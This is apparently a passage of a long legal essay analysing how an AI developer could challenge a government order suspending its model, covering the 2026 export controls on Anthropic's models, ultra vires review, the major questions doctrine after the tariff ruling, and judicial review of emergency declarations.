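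Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that builds software for lawyers, used Fable 5 and had developers working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and said it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Anthropic did not join the case and, when asked about it, thanked the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter.

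The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

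Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Legion might have been able to continue, because Lutnick had expressly kept the right to reimpose his order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his challenge to the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to keep paying lawyers, so the government's largest intervention yet against a commercial AI model ended after 18 days without a ruling.

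### Challenging an order when the APA is closed

If Legion had continued, its first serious problem would have been ECRA's exemption from the APA, which makes even the APA's consent to suits against the government unavailable. A challenger therefore has to rely on the older principle that a suit to stop an official from acting without legal power is not really a suit against the United States.

Courts can generally still hear constitutional claims when review under the APA is unavailable. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after learning that he was gay, under a statute that let its director fire anyone whose removal seemed advisable. The Supreme Court would not review the dismissal under the APA but allowed the constitutional claims to proceed, because Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar them. ECRA's exemption mentions only the APA, so a company could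 still argue that an export order violated its rights to speech or fair procedure.

A challenger could not simply relabel a statutory complaint as a constitutional one. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard from closure. They argued that officials had violated the procedures in the base-closing statute, and that the president had therefore acted unconstitutionally by accepting their recommendation. The Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion granted by statute.

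*Dalton* matters most if the president signs the order, since the APA does not apply to presidents. The developer could still argue that the statute does not give the president this power, as the importers successfully did in the tariff case. It would have much more trouble arguing that the president was wrong about how dangerous Model M is.

Ultra vires review is the remaining route for a claim that an agency broke its statute. The classic example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A labor statute barred the labor board from putting professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it, but the board combined them without a vote. The Supreme Court let the professionals sue even though the usual route to court was closed.

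Few cases are so clear, but the Court required such clarity in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and a local landowner objected, but the commission had not admitted them as parties to its licensing proceeding, and the statute allowed only parties to appeal. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, would not let them bring an ultra vires claim instead, which he called a "Hail Mary pass," borrowing an earlier court's phrase. He wrote that the agency must have acted entirely beyond its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way to get judicial review, or has barred any review beyond what the statute provides.

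ECRA provides no other route to court for most orders and does not expressly bar all review, so ultra vires review probably remains possible, though such claims are hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. ECRA's exemption from the APA meant the company had to sue outside that statute, and the court found no clear breach of a specific statutory command.

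Legion would have faced the same test. Under ordinary review, its argument that remote access is not an export would have had a good chance, because a judge would have looked for the best reading of the statute and BIS's own opinions supported Legion. Under ultra vires review, the argument is much weaker, because no provision of ECRA forbids BIS to treat remote access as an export. The argument about public notice comes closer to showing that the government violated a specific command, because ECRA requires notice and comment when the government identifies an emerging technology. But the same section allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required, and the government would say that Lutnick did this. Legion could answer that interim controls apply only to technologies the government has already identified.

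Whether a court could review the 90-day order would depend heavily on its wording. If the Secretary cited ECRA and ordered the developer to stop serving everyone, the order would cover far more than exports. The developer could argue that the Secretary was not performing a function under ECRA, so the exemption does not apply and it can sue under the APA. The government would object that any challenger could then escape the exemption by claiming that an official had misread the statute. A judge would probably find the developer's argument more persuasive as applied to customers in Ohio than to customers in France.

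A Secretary who restricted only foreign users would avoid much of this argument. But if the developer could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, as Anthropic could not, Model M would still go offline for everyone. The narrower order could therefore have the same practical effect as a broader one while being easier to defend in court. Developers can reduce this risk by building a reliable way to verify nationality before they need it, though their customers may dislike the checks.

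### Control without an order

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review in which developers can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic had given officials an early look at its new model and worked with them on its risks, but export controls followed anyway, and HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the process is. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and calls the June 12 letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed."

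On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI could probably have legally refused the request, but it had just seen officials force a competitor's best models offline within hours.

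The arrangements became less transparent over the following months. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described them as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it.

An informal request is hard to challenge because it may not be a final agency action. The finality test gives different answers for the arrangements of 2026:

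| Arrangement | Final agency action? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The June 12 letter to Anthropic | Almost certainly | It imposed a license requirement at once, backed by penalties. ECRA still closes the APA. |
| The June 30 decision to lift the controls | Doubtful as to the commitments | The decision removed a legal burden, and the company agreed to the commitments. |
| The executive order on voluntary review | No | The president is not an agency, and no developer has to take part. |
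| The request to limit GPT-5.6 | Probably not | A refusal would have broken no known rule. |
| The unpublished framework | Unclear | The answer depends on its text and on how officials use it. |

The clearest final action in the table came under the statute that bars APA review. The APA might cover much of the rest, but a challenger would struggle to find an action it applies to.

A court may review a policy even if the government calls it voluntary. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a document that the Environmental Protection Agency had labeled as guidance, because the agency was treating it as binding in practice. A developer could make a similar argument about the AI framework if it could show that officials punish companies that decline pre-release review. The sequence of events in June would help, but the developer would need evidence that the government restricted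 Fable because of a refusal to cooperate and not because of a jailbreak, and the government usually holds that kind of evidence.

The company with the best claim may also prefer not to sue, because a developer that depends on officials for its next release has reason to stay on good terms with them. Its customers have less to lose from a lawsuit, but they would have to show standing, the legal stake needed to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whose posts social media companies had restricted lacked standing to sue over government pressure on the platforms, mainly because they could not show that the pressure had caused the restrictions and would do so again. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have to show that OpenAI held the model back because of the government and not out of its own caution. OpenAI's public statements would make this easier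 than it was for the social media users.

Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued the administration in federal court in Washington for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models. Suits for government records normally rest on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents without showing that the underlying policy injured them. The judge decides afresh whether the government may withhold the documents, and the agency must justify its refusal. The government can still withhold properly classified material and companies' trade secrets, which might cover much of the framework. Winning would not cancel any part of the review system, but the documents might show whether officials treat it as mandatory. A developer would need to prove that they do before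 a court could review the system.

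## When courts demand clear authorization from Congress

If an older statute could, on a generous reading, cover a shutdown of Model M, the developer would turn to its third argument, that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to let one official switch off a leading AI model. This argument relies on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Courts used the doctrine to block some of the government's largest measures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Only three justices relied on it in the 2026 tariff ruling, so it played a smaller part there than it first appears.

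### The signs of a major question

Normally a court upholds the government's action if it falls within the best reading of the statute. In a major case, the action can fit the statute's words and still be unlawful because the words are too general to support so much power. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that this stricter approach applies when the government claims a power so large, or so historically unusual, that a judge has "reason to hesitate" before concluding that Congress meant to grant it.

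Size alone does not defeat the government, since Congress sometimes grants enormous powers in general words. Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh collected four clues that the Court has used to decide whether an authorization is clear enough:

- Has the government discovered a new power in an old statute that Congress wrote for a different problem?
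- How did earlier officials read the statute? In 2000 the Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had long insisted that it could not.
- Does the power match the agency's job? In 2021 the Court blocked a nationwide ban on evictions that came from a public health agency.
- Is the wording obscure? Judges doubt that Congress would put a power to remake an industry in a little-used corner of a statute.

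Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett had identified the same clues in earlier cases. Gorsuch cautions that the list is not complete, and that an agency acting clearly within its expertise can still lose if nobody has read the statute that way before.

### Two emergencies before the tariffs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards and can issue temporary emergency standards quickly. In November 2021 it told large employers to require workers to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. The rule covered 84 million people. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend it.

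The majority accepted that the virus spread in many workplaces, but it also spread at home, in schools and at sports events, and the Court called it a "universal risk" (quoted in Poynter, 2022). Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, and regulating the hazards of daily life would greatly expand that power. OSHA had never adopted a similar rule, which the Court considered a "telling indication" that the agency lacked the power to do so (reported by SCOTUSblog). The dissenters answered that the statute was broad and expressly provided for emergency standards, and that the crisis was immense.

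On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court let the government require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers. That statute also did not mention vaccines, but it let the health department set safety conditions for healthcare facilities, and state vaccination rules for healthcare workers were already common. The vote was five to four, and only Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The two rulings suggest that an agency's emergency rule is more likely to survive in court if it regulates an industry the agency already supervises.

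*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a statute that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student-loan rules during a national emergency. The Secretary relied on it to cancel $430 billion of debt. The government argued that courts should read such a law broadly because its "whole point" was to give officials discretion when something unforeseen happened. The Court rejected that argument, again by six votes to three. A Secretary defending the 90-day order would probably make much the same argument, since few members of Congress foresaw AI models that could attack a power grid.

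### What six justices held about tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He used IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, to impose tariffs, including a 25 percent duty on most imports from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent for a time. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign-linked property, and the government defended the tariffs under that statute alone. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

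On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against the president. Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that explain why the statute does not authorize tariffs, so this reasoning binds other courts.

Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. The government conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. IEEPA grants its powers in nine verbs, including "investigate," "block," "regulate" and "prohibit," but never mentions tariffs or duties. The dictionary meaning of "regulate" is very broad, yet the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It admitted, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it.

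The verbs around "regulate" also counted against the government, because they let a president restrict or control dealings with foreigners but not raise money. IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs since Congress passed it in 1977.

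The government replied that a president who can ban imports must also be able to take a milder step, such as charging a fee for them. Kavanaugh agreed, pointing out that under the majority's reading a president could block every import from China but could not impose a one-dollar tariff. The majority answered that tariffs differ from the statute's other tools "in kind, not degree," because they raise revenue from American importers.

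The ruling is narrower than a general judgment on emergency powers. The Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. It also left aside the trade court's separate ruling that some of the tariffs did not "deal with" the declared emergencies.

### What only three justices joined

In another part of the opinion, which only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts argued under the major questions doctrine that the president needed clear authorization from Congress and did not have it. Other tariff statutes use words like "duty," and many limit how high the tariffs can go or how long they can last. Under the government's reading of IEEPA, a president could escape these limits by declaring an emergency. The stakes were also far larger than in earlier cases. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and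 support international agreements worth $15 trillion.

Roberts then rejected an exception for emergency statutes, noting that the Court had already refused one in *Biden v. Nebraska*. He also pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis. If declaring an emergency relaxed the rules for reading a statute, presidents would have a strong reason to declare emergencies and keep them in force. Roberts also refused to exempt tariffs on the ground that they involve foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone.

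Kagan, writing also for Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation were enough to decide the case. She counted 99 possible powers in IEEPA by combining its nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, and a tariff would be the only one that raised revenue. Quotas and quarantines fit well because, like the other powers, they restrict dealings in foreign property. Jackson added that the committee reports behind IEEPA describe a power to control and freeze property, not to tax it.

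Gorsuch accused the three of inconsistency. In the vaccine, eviction, climate and student-loan cases, Kagan and others had interpreted emergency or regulatory powers broadly, and Gorsuch thought they were now applying the doctrine without admitting it. Kagan replied that ordinary interpretation can favor the government under one statute but not another. Ronald Levin, an administrative law professor, sides with Kagan in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review. He calls Gorsuch's criticism odd because the statutes dealt with such different subjects.

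### Gorsuch and Barrett on the babysitter

Gorsuch and Barrett agreed that the tariffs were unlawful under the doctrine but disagreed about what the doctrine is. Much of their argument concerns a hypothetical Barrett had used in *Biden v. Nebraska*, in which a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, and they spend a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but most people would think the babysitter had gone too far.

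Justice Barrett grounds the major questions doctrine in how people ordinarily understand language. A reasonable reader considers context, which for a statute includes the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress, and so expects Congress to make the largest policy choices itself. On this view, the doctrine helps a judge find a statute's most natural meaning but does not let the judge reject that meaning for a narrower one.

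Gorsuch instead thinks the example shows that a babysitter needs clearer permission because a babysitter acts on someone else's authority. If the parent had said the same words to the other parent, nobody would object to the trip. Gorsuch traces the same principle through old cases on companies, towns and business agents. In one English case from 1841, the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owners' credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. Congress is in the owners' position, with the added problem that a president can veto a law that takes a power back. Gorsuch therefore wants a firm rule that an official has no extraordinary power without clear authorization, even if the ordinary meaning of the words would cover it.

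Barrett objected that courts should not use such a rule to defeat what Congress enacted. If the Constitution allows Congress to give the executive a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" She would accept less obvious signs that Congress meant to grant a power, but she understood Gorsuch to require precise words every time.

The disagreement would affect the 90-day order only in a close case. Suppose a judge concluded that the most natural reading of an old statute covered Model M, though Congress had never mentioned AI or anything like it. Barrett would probably let the order stand on that point, while Gorsuch might not. Lim (2026) argues in *What Makes a Question “Major”?* that relying on common sense makes the doctrine less stable, because once common sense includes the structure of the Constitution, the clarity required may depend on which justice is reading the statute.

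### Kavanaugh on foreign affairs

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, agreed that the tariffs were of major significance but thought Congress had clearly authorized them. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports, which the government later defended in court under an older statute that also used the words "regulate" and "importation." A court upheld that tariff in 1975, two years before Congress reused the words in IEEPA. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Gorsuch examined the same history and found that three of the four clues favored the challengers, since Nixon's tariff was the only such use of those words in 85 years.

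Kavanaugh's second argument could matter more for AI. The Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and Kavanaugh would exempt such statutes entirely. He reasoned that Congress deliberately uses general words in this field because it cannot foresee every threat and wants the president to be able to respond. The dissent cites *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which a general authorization to use military force covered the detention of an American citizen captured with the Taliban. It also cites a 1981 case about President Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, which no statute specifically allowed.

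Gorsuch would make a narrower exception. In his view, the doctrine may have less force where the Constitution gives the president some power of his own, such as his power as commander in chief. That explains *Hamdi*, because detaining enemy fighters is part of waging war. An exception for everything that touches foreign affairs would cover far more. Gorsuch pointed out that climate change and pandemics also cross borders, and that the Court had applied the doctrine to both.

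An order against Model M could fall on either side of this line. Foreign hackers might use the model, and foreign customers certainly would, but switching it off for a hospital in Ohio is mostly a domestic act. Under Kavanaugh's version, the government would emphasize the foreign threat. Under Gorsuch's, it would also have to identify a power that the president holds independently of Congress, and there is no obvious presidential power to shut down a private company's product in peacetime.

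### Which propositions have five votes

As the Congressional Research Service explains, only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are the opinion of the Court. Adding votes from the majority to votes from the dissent does not create a precedent, but it gives a fair idea of how the same nine justices might rule next.

| Proposition | Support in the tariff case | Force in later cases |
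|---|---|---|
| IEEPA does not authorize tariffs | Six: Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Binding |
| IEEPA lets a president block some imports or prohibit some transactions | All nine accepted this | Its outer limits were not at issue |
| Tariffs on this scale are a major question | Six: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Persuasive, since three were dissenting |
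| The doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes | Three: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | *Biden v. Nebraska* already points the same way for domestic emergencies |
| The doctrine applies to foreign affairs statutes | Three at most: Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Open |
| Foreign affairs statutes are exempt | Three: Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Open |
| The doctrine can override a statute's most natural reading | Four fairly clearly: Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Disputed |

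Kavanaugh counted some of the votes in a footnote. Three justices would exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine, and three others do not use the doctrine at all, so six would decide a foreign affairs case without it. He concluded that whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs was at least an open question. Roberts could supply the fifth vote on whether the doctrine can override the natural reading of a statute. Roberts quoted Barrett's earlier opinion at length but joined neither concurrence, and he did not have to choose between them to decide the tariff case.

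### Whether the doctrine came out weaker

Levin thinks the doctrine looks more tenuous after the case, because nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided any question about IEEPA differently without it. The doctrine may therefore have added nothing to the result. Levin also considers Barrett's support for it "nominal at best" if she regards it as ordinary interpretation. In Levin's view, the Court is unlikely to abandon the doctrine openly but may rely on it less.

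The first point is persuasive. As Kavanaugh describes the doctrine, it makes a difference only when the government would win under an ordinary reading of the statute, and six justices thought the government lost under that reading. The second point seems overstated. Barrett joined Roberts's discussion of the doctrine in full. She had already said in 2023 that the doctrine was a way of reading words in context, and she voted against the government in the student-loan case on that understanding. A litigant who needs Barrett's vote in a domestic case has no strong reason to think it has become easier or harder to get.

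Others saw the ruling as a sign that the major questions doctrine is strong, or at least consistently applied. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Decision Does Little to Check Trump’s Unilateral Actions* concedes that the standards for a major question are "amorphous and manipulable" but argues that the Court has now answered the fear that conservative justices would use the doctrine only against Democratic presidents. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the decision to affect delegated powers well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

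The case weakened the doctrine most in foreign affairs, where it had never been established. In domestic cases, the earlier rulings still bind the lower courts, so a trial judge hearing a challenge to the 90-day order could not ignore them just because three justices dislike them.

### One product or a licensing system

The government's simplest reply to the developer is that the 90-day order is too small to raise a major question. The order covers one product and ends on a fixed date, and most customers could use another model in the meantime. Even if Model M earned $20 billion a year, a 90-day shutdown would cost the developer about $5 billion in sales, a little over 1 percent of the student debt at issue in *Biden v. Nebraska* and a tiny fraction of the sums in the tariff case.

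Five billion dollars might be enough, though. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to move power generation away from coal, the Court counted "billions of dollars in compliance costs" among the signs of a major question. The developer's customers would also lose money, and some might have built their whole business on the model.

The developer has a stronger argument about the power the Secretary claims by issuing the order. When Roberts discussed economic and political significance, he considered the authority the president had claimed as well as the tariffs already in force. If an old statute lets the Secretary stop Model M because of ten test runs, it presumably lets the Secretary stop any other model on similar evidence and renew each order when it expires. Developers would soon want the department's approval before every release. In practice, that would be a licensing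 system that Congress has not enacted, and it would affect a large part of the economy. The concern is not fanciful, since the Commerce Secretary imposed a worldwide license requirement on Anthropic in June 2026.

The government can answer that Kavanaugh described the trigger as a major "action," and that judges should decide the case in front of them instead of the worst one the developer can imagine. This answer is stronger if the statute requires a specific finding about a specific threat, because upholding one order then does not commit the court to accepting a general licensing power. If the statute contains no real limits, the government will struggle to explain why the next order would be different.

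IEEPA's wording favors the government more in the case of a shutdown order than it did in the tariff case, which the president lost because "regulate" does not mean "tax." An order to stop serving a model does not tax anyone, and IEEPA expressly lets the president "block," "prevent" and "prohibit" transactions. Kagan's reasoning would help too, since a shutdown restricts dealings much as the other 98 powers do. But the statute's powers apply only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. The tariff ruling does not show that Model M is such property when an American company serves it to American customers, and a judge would be right to want clearer words before setting aside that requirement.

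Kavanaugh worried that the three justices' approach might make even quotas unlawful, because presidents impose both quotas and tariffs under the same general words, and quotas can do more economic damage. The developer could use this reasoning to argue that a sweeping order might need clear authorization even when it fits one of IEEPA's verbs. But the majority gave this argument little support, because it treated blocking imports as an ordinary use of the statute.

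The four clues give the Secretary mixed support. The Commerce Department has long controlled exports of sensitive technology, so an order about foreign users falls within its usual work. Protecting power grids does not, although the department has some experience with cybersecurity because it restricts the export of hacking tools. The department's past readings are a bigger problem under the export statute. It has advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and suddenly reversing that advice would resemble the tobacco case.

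The objection would be much weaker if Congress had used any of the three wordings considered earlier, because each lets the Secretary suspend an AI model. Even Gorsuch does not require particular words; for tariffs, he would have accepted any phrase that clearly described a tax on imports. A developer could still complain that "as the Secretary determines" gives one official too much discretion, but it could hardly claim that Congress had hidden the power to suspend AI models in a statute about something else.

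Without such a statute, the Secretary has a reason to limit the order to foreign users. The developer could expect at most three justices to consider the major questions doctrine if the order covered only exports, but six if it shut down the whole American market, with Barrett applying the doctrine more gently than Gorsuch. The export statute also precludes ordinary APA review, so a challenger to the limited order would probably have to show that the Secretary had violated a specific prohibition, and acting without clear authorization would not qualify. The developer could recast the argument as a constitutional claim, since Gorsuch grounds the doctrine in the Constitution, but *Dalton v. Specter* would be an obstacle.

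## Whether courts will question the declaration of an emergency

Some statutes allow an order only in an emergency. An emergency declaration is the formal act by which a president or agency head states that an emergency exists and so unlocks special powers. The developer's fourth argument against the 90-day order is that a worrying test result, with no attack and no victim, does not justify one. That argument could mean any of three things:

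- There is no emergency.
- There may be an emergency, but not of the kind the statute describes.
- The shutdown does nothing about the emergency that the government has declared.

Courts usually refuse to decide whether an emergency exists. Since 2025 several have been willing to check whether the facts match the words Congress used, and one has struck down a measure because it did not address the declared threat. Courts still prefer to decide these cases by interpreting the statute, which lets them avoid contradicting the government about the facts.

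### Declaring an emergency

Presidents declare most emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define "emergency". The president has to notify Congress of the declaration and renew it every year. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive this way without giving the president a chance to veto, and Congress changed the procedure. It now needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

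Courts have not made up for this weak check. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a militiaman who refused to report for duty in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that when a statute lets someone act on their own opinion of certain facts, that person is "the sole and exclusive judge of the existence of those facts." In 1975 the appeals court that upheld President Nixon's import surcharge declined to ask whether Nixon had declared the emergency in good faith. But it said a declaration was "not a talisman," and that the measure must bear a reasonable relation to the emergency.

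The twelve states that sued over the 2025 tariffs did not challenge the declarations under the National Emergencies Act. A declaration does little by itself, because the president still needs another statute that grants a power, and that statute may set its own conditions. The states had a stronger case for challenging the president's use of that other statute.

### "Unusual and extraordinary"

IEEPA sets such conditions. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and come from abroad, and the president may use the statute's powers only to "deal with" that threat. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), the first major ruling on the tariffs, three judges of the U.S. Court of International Trade had to decide whether a court could enforce these conditions. The government argued that courts could not, because there is no legal standard for how serious a threat must be and the assessment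 is a matter of policy.

The judges answered that courts often apply vague terms to economic predictions, such as when they review whether imports threaten an American industry with "material injury." They also noted that Congress did not write IEEPA to apply whenever the president "finds" or "determines" that a threat exists, although it has used those words in other statutes. More generally, they argued that a president has the most authority when acting with Congress's permission and the least when acting against its wishes. If courts had to accept the president's own view of what Congress had permitted, every president would always have the most authority.

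The government replied that the conditions would still matter without judicial review, because the president has a duty to obey them and Congress can consider them when it reviews an emergency. The judges asked what would happen if a president did not obey the conditions. They thought Congress should not have to pass a second statute to enforce the first.

The U.S. Court of International Trade never had to decide whether a threat was "unusual and extraordinary," which is harder than saying that courts can decide it. The court struck down the worldwide tariffs on other grounds, so it left open whether a trade deficit can be such a threat. In the challenge to the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, the states did not dispute that the drug trade qualified.

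The government appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears trade appeals. In August 2025, in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, seven judges ruled against the tariffs solely because the power to "regulate" imports did not cover tariffs like these. They did not discuss whether the threats were extraordinary. Judge Richard Taranto and three other dissenters thought that IEEPA did allow tariffs, so they had to consider that question.

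Taranto wrote that courts owe the president considerable deference on this point because it involves facts, predictions and policy, and because the APA's duty to give reasons does not apply to presidents. But the dissenters did not consider the finding wholly unreviewable. In their view, a court could in principle hold that a president had exceeded the statute, but only after making full allowance for judgments that are "not subject to objective proof of error." In an older trade case, the Federal Circuit had said it would intervene only for a "clear misconstruction" of a statute. Taranto acknowledged that this standard might conflict with *Loper Bright* if it let a president keep a misreading that was not clearly wrong.

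The challengers argued that trade deficits are old and therefore not unusual. Taranto answered that President Trump had described particular harms, including lost manufacturing capacity and a defense industry that depended on foreign adversaries, and had not declared an emergency over trade deficits as such. The president had also found that the goods deficit had grown by more than 40 percent in five years. The challengers did not dispute those claims or deny that a problem can build slowly and then suddenly become a crisis.

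If other judges follow this approach, the developer of Model M would have to rebut the specific reasons in the declaration, not just point out that hackers have threatened power grids for years. Government lawyers can draft those reasons with a lawsuit in mind.

### "Deal with"

The U.S. Court of International Trade was much stricter about whether the drug tariffs addressed the threat. President Trump had declared that Canada, Mexico and China were failing to stop traffickers, and the government said that tariffs would press them to do more. The judges held that "deal with" requires a direct link between an act and a problem, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back the river. They found no such link here, because a tax on lawful imports does not itself arrest any traffickers.

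The government also suggested that tariffs would discourage smugglers from hiding drugs in ordinary shipments. The judges did not find that reason in the president's orders, which concerned foreign governments' failures in general. They were concerned that a president could justify any use of IEEPA as pressure on somebody, which would make the condition meaningless. They said they were not judging whether pressure was wise or would work.

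This reasoning is rather broad, because presidents often use sanctions as pressure. In its 1981 ruling on Americans' claims against Iran, the Supreme Court described frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip," without suggesting that this was improper. The judges could answer that freezing a hostile government's money also deprives it of that money, whereas a tariff on Canadian lumber has no direct effect on drug dealers. But many sanctions would fall somewhere between these two examples.

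Taranto concluded in dissent that IEEPA contains no rule against leverage. Neither the Federal Circuit majority nor, later, the Supreme Court decided the point. Other judges therefore do not have to follow the ruling on "deal with", but they may find it persuasive, and it is the best recent argument for challengers.

### The Campbell coal plant

The closest precedent for an agency making a technical finding of emergency comes from electricity regulation. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run when the Secretary "determines" that an emergency exists. The causes listed in the statute include a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of electricity or generating facilities. In May 2025, shortly before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to keep running for 90 days. The department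 later issued more orders for Campbell and used the same authority to keep other aging plants open.

The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning the closure. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its plan after finding that the replacement sources would more than make up for the lost power. Three states and a group of environmental organizations challenged the order. The company joined the case only to protect its right to recover costs from electricity customers.

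On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, cancelled the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The vote was 3–0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, 2026). Judge Nina Pillard wrote that section 202(c) is "best read" to require a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than the states. The circumstances the department described in its order did not meet this standard.

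The statute leaves the determination to the Secretary, but the judges defined "emergency" themselves and could then compare their definition with the department's own account of the situation. A court can do this without forecasting Michigan's electricity supply itself. For the 90-day order, the ruling suggests that "as the Secretary determines" would protect the Secretary's reading of the test results better than it would protect the Secretary's definition of an emergency.

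Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning is specific to the electricity industry. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close. Section 202(c) follows two provisions that rely on states and utilities to prevent shortages, and the government had previously used it for short crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. The court concluded from this that Congress meant Section 202(c) as a last resort. States have no comparable history of approving AI models, so the Commerce Secretary could argue that nobody else could act.

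The judges also worried that the department's reading would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and ignore the limits built into state planning. A developer could make a similar complaint about an official who chooses which AI models may operate.

Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) presents the ruling as the government's first court defeat over these orders. The defeat was limited, because the court cancelled only the first order in the series, which had expired more than a year earlier. Jones (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*, notes that other disputes over the plant's extended operation remained unresolved in late September. When the court ruled, a separate federal regulator was considering the question of who pays.

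### Troops in Los Angeles and Chicago

Two disputes over the National Guard show how much courts can defer to a president's factual judgment. In 2025 President Trump took control of state Guard troops over the objections of governors. The statute allows this during an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws." It lets the president decide how many troops are necessary, but it states the conditions for taking control as facts and does not mention the president's opinion of them.

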